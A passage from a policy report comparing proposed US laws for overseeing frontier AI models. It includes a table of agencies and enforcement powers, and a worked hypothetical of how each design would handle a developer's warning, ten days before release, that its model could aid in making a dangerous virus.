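| Trahan's revision | Office of AI Security | Corrective orders | Depends on the final text | Summary released, full text promised |
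| SAFE AI Act | Not named in the announcement | Emergency power to stop it | Kept, and states can go further | Outline |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST for standards; several testers | Enforcement undecided | No preemption announced | Principles only |
| Senate draft of September | Under negotiation | Government can block release | Overridden | No text published when reported |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Energy Department | No release without taking part in tests | No preemption clause | Introduced in 2025, no known vote |
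| Great American AI Act | CAISI, Commerce | No power to block release | Displaced on model development for three years | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| Present agencies with a council | Shared | Existing powers only | Unchanged | Possible by executive order |

### A warning ten days before release

Suppose a developer tells the government on June 1 that its new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The model's safeguards usually block such requests but sometimes fail. The developer plans to release the model to the public on June 11 and believes it can fix the problem by then.

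If the present agencies kept their roles and a council coordinated them, CAISI could call a meeting on June 2 and ask the Energy Department's laboratories to test the safeguards. The council could ask the company to wait. If the company refused, BIS might restrict foreigners' access, relying on the same doubtful reading of the law as in June 2026, but no agency would clearly have the power to stop a release limited to Americans. The company could not appeal a request, and courts could review an export order only narrowly.

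Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could demand the company's model and test records. The company could not lawfully release the model if it refused, but if it cooperated, it could release the model on June 11 even if the test went badly. The bill creates no special appeal, so a company that disputed a demand would probably have to sue in federal district court under general administrative law.

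The FRONTIER Act would not clearly require the company to report the danger on June 1, because a dangerous ability is not an "incident" until something goes wrong. An auditor who learned of it might have to report it. Once informed, the Commerce Secretary could give the company a week to fix the safeguards and, if they still failed, issue a provisional order on June 9. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it.

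The company could apply for a hearing on June 10. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chose, would have until July 10 to decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The order would lapse by July 17 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one, which could last 90 days and be renewed. Unless it had a constitutional claim, the company could go to the federal district court in Washington, and from there to the D.C. Circuit, only after a final order.

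Of the three designs, only the FRONTIER Act would reliably stop the release in time. But the company's first appeal would go to the department that issued the order, and it might wait more than five weeks for an outside judge to look at the evidence. If Congress required a judge's approval after 14 days, the Secretary could still act on June 9, and the company would have a court hearing by June 23.
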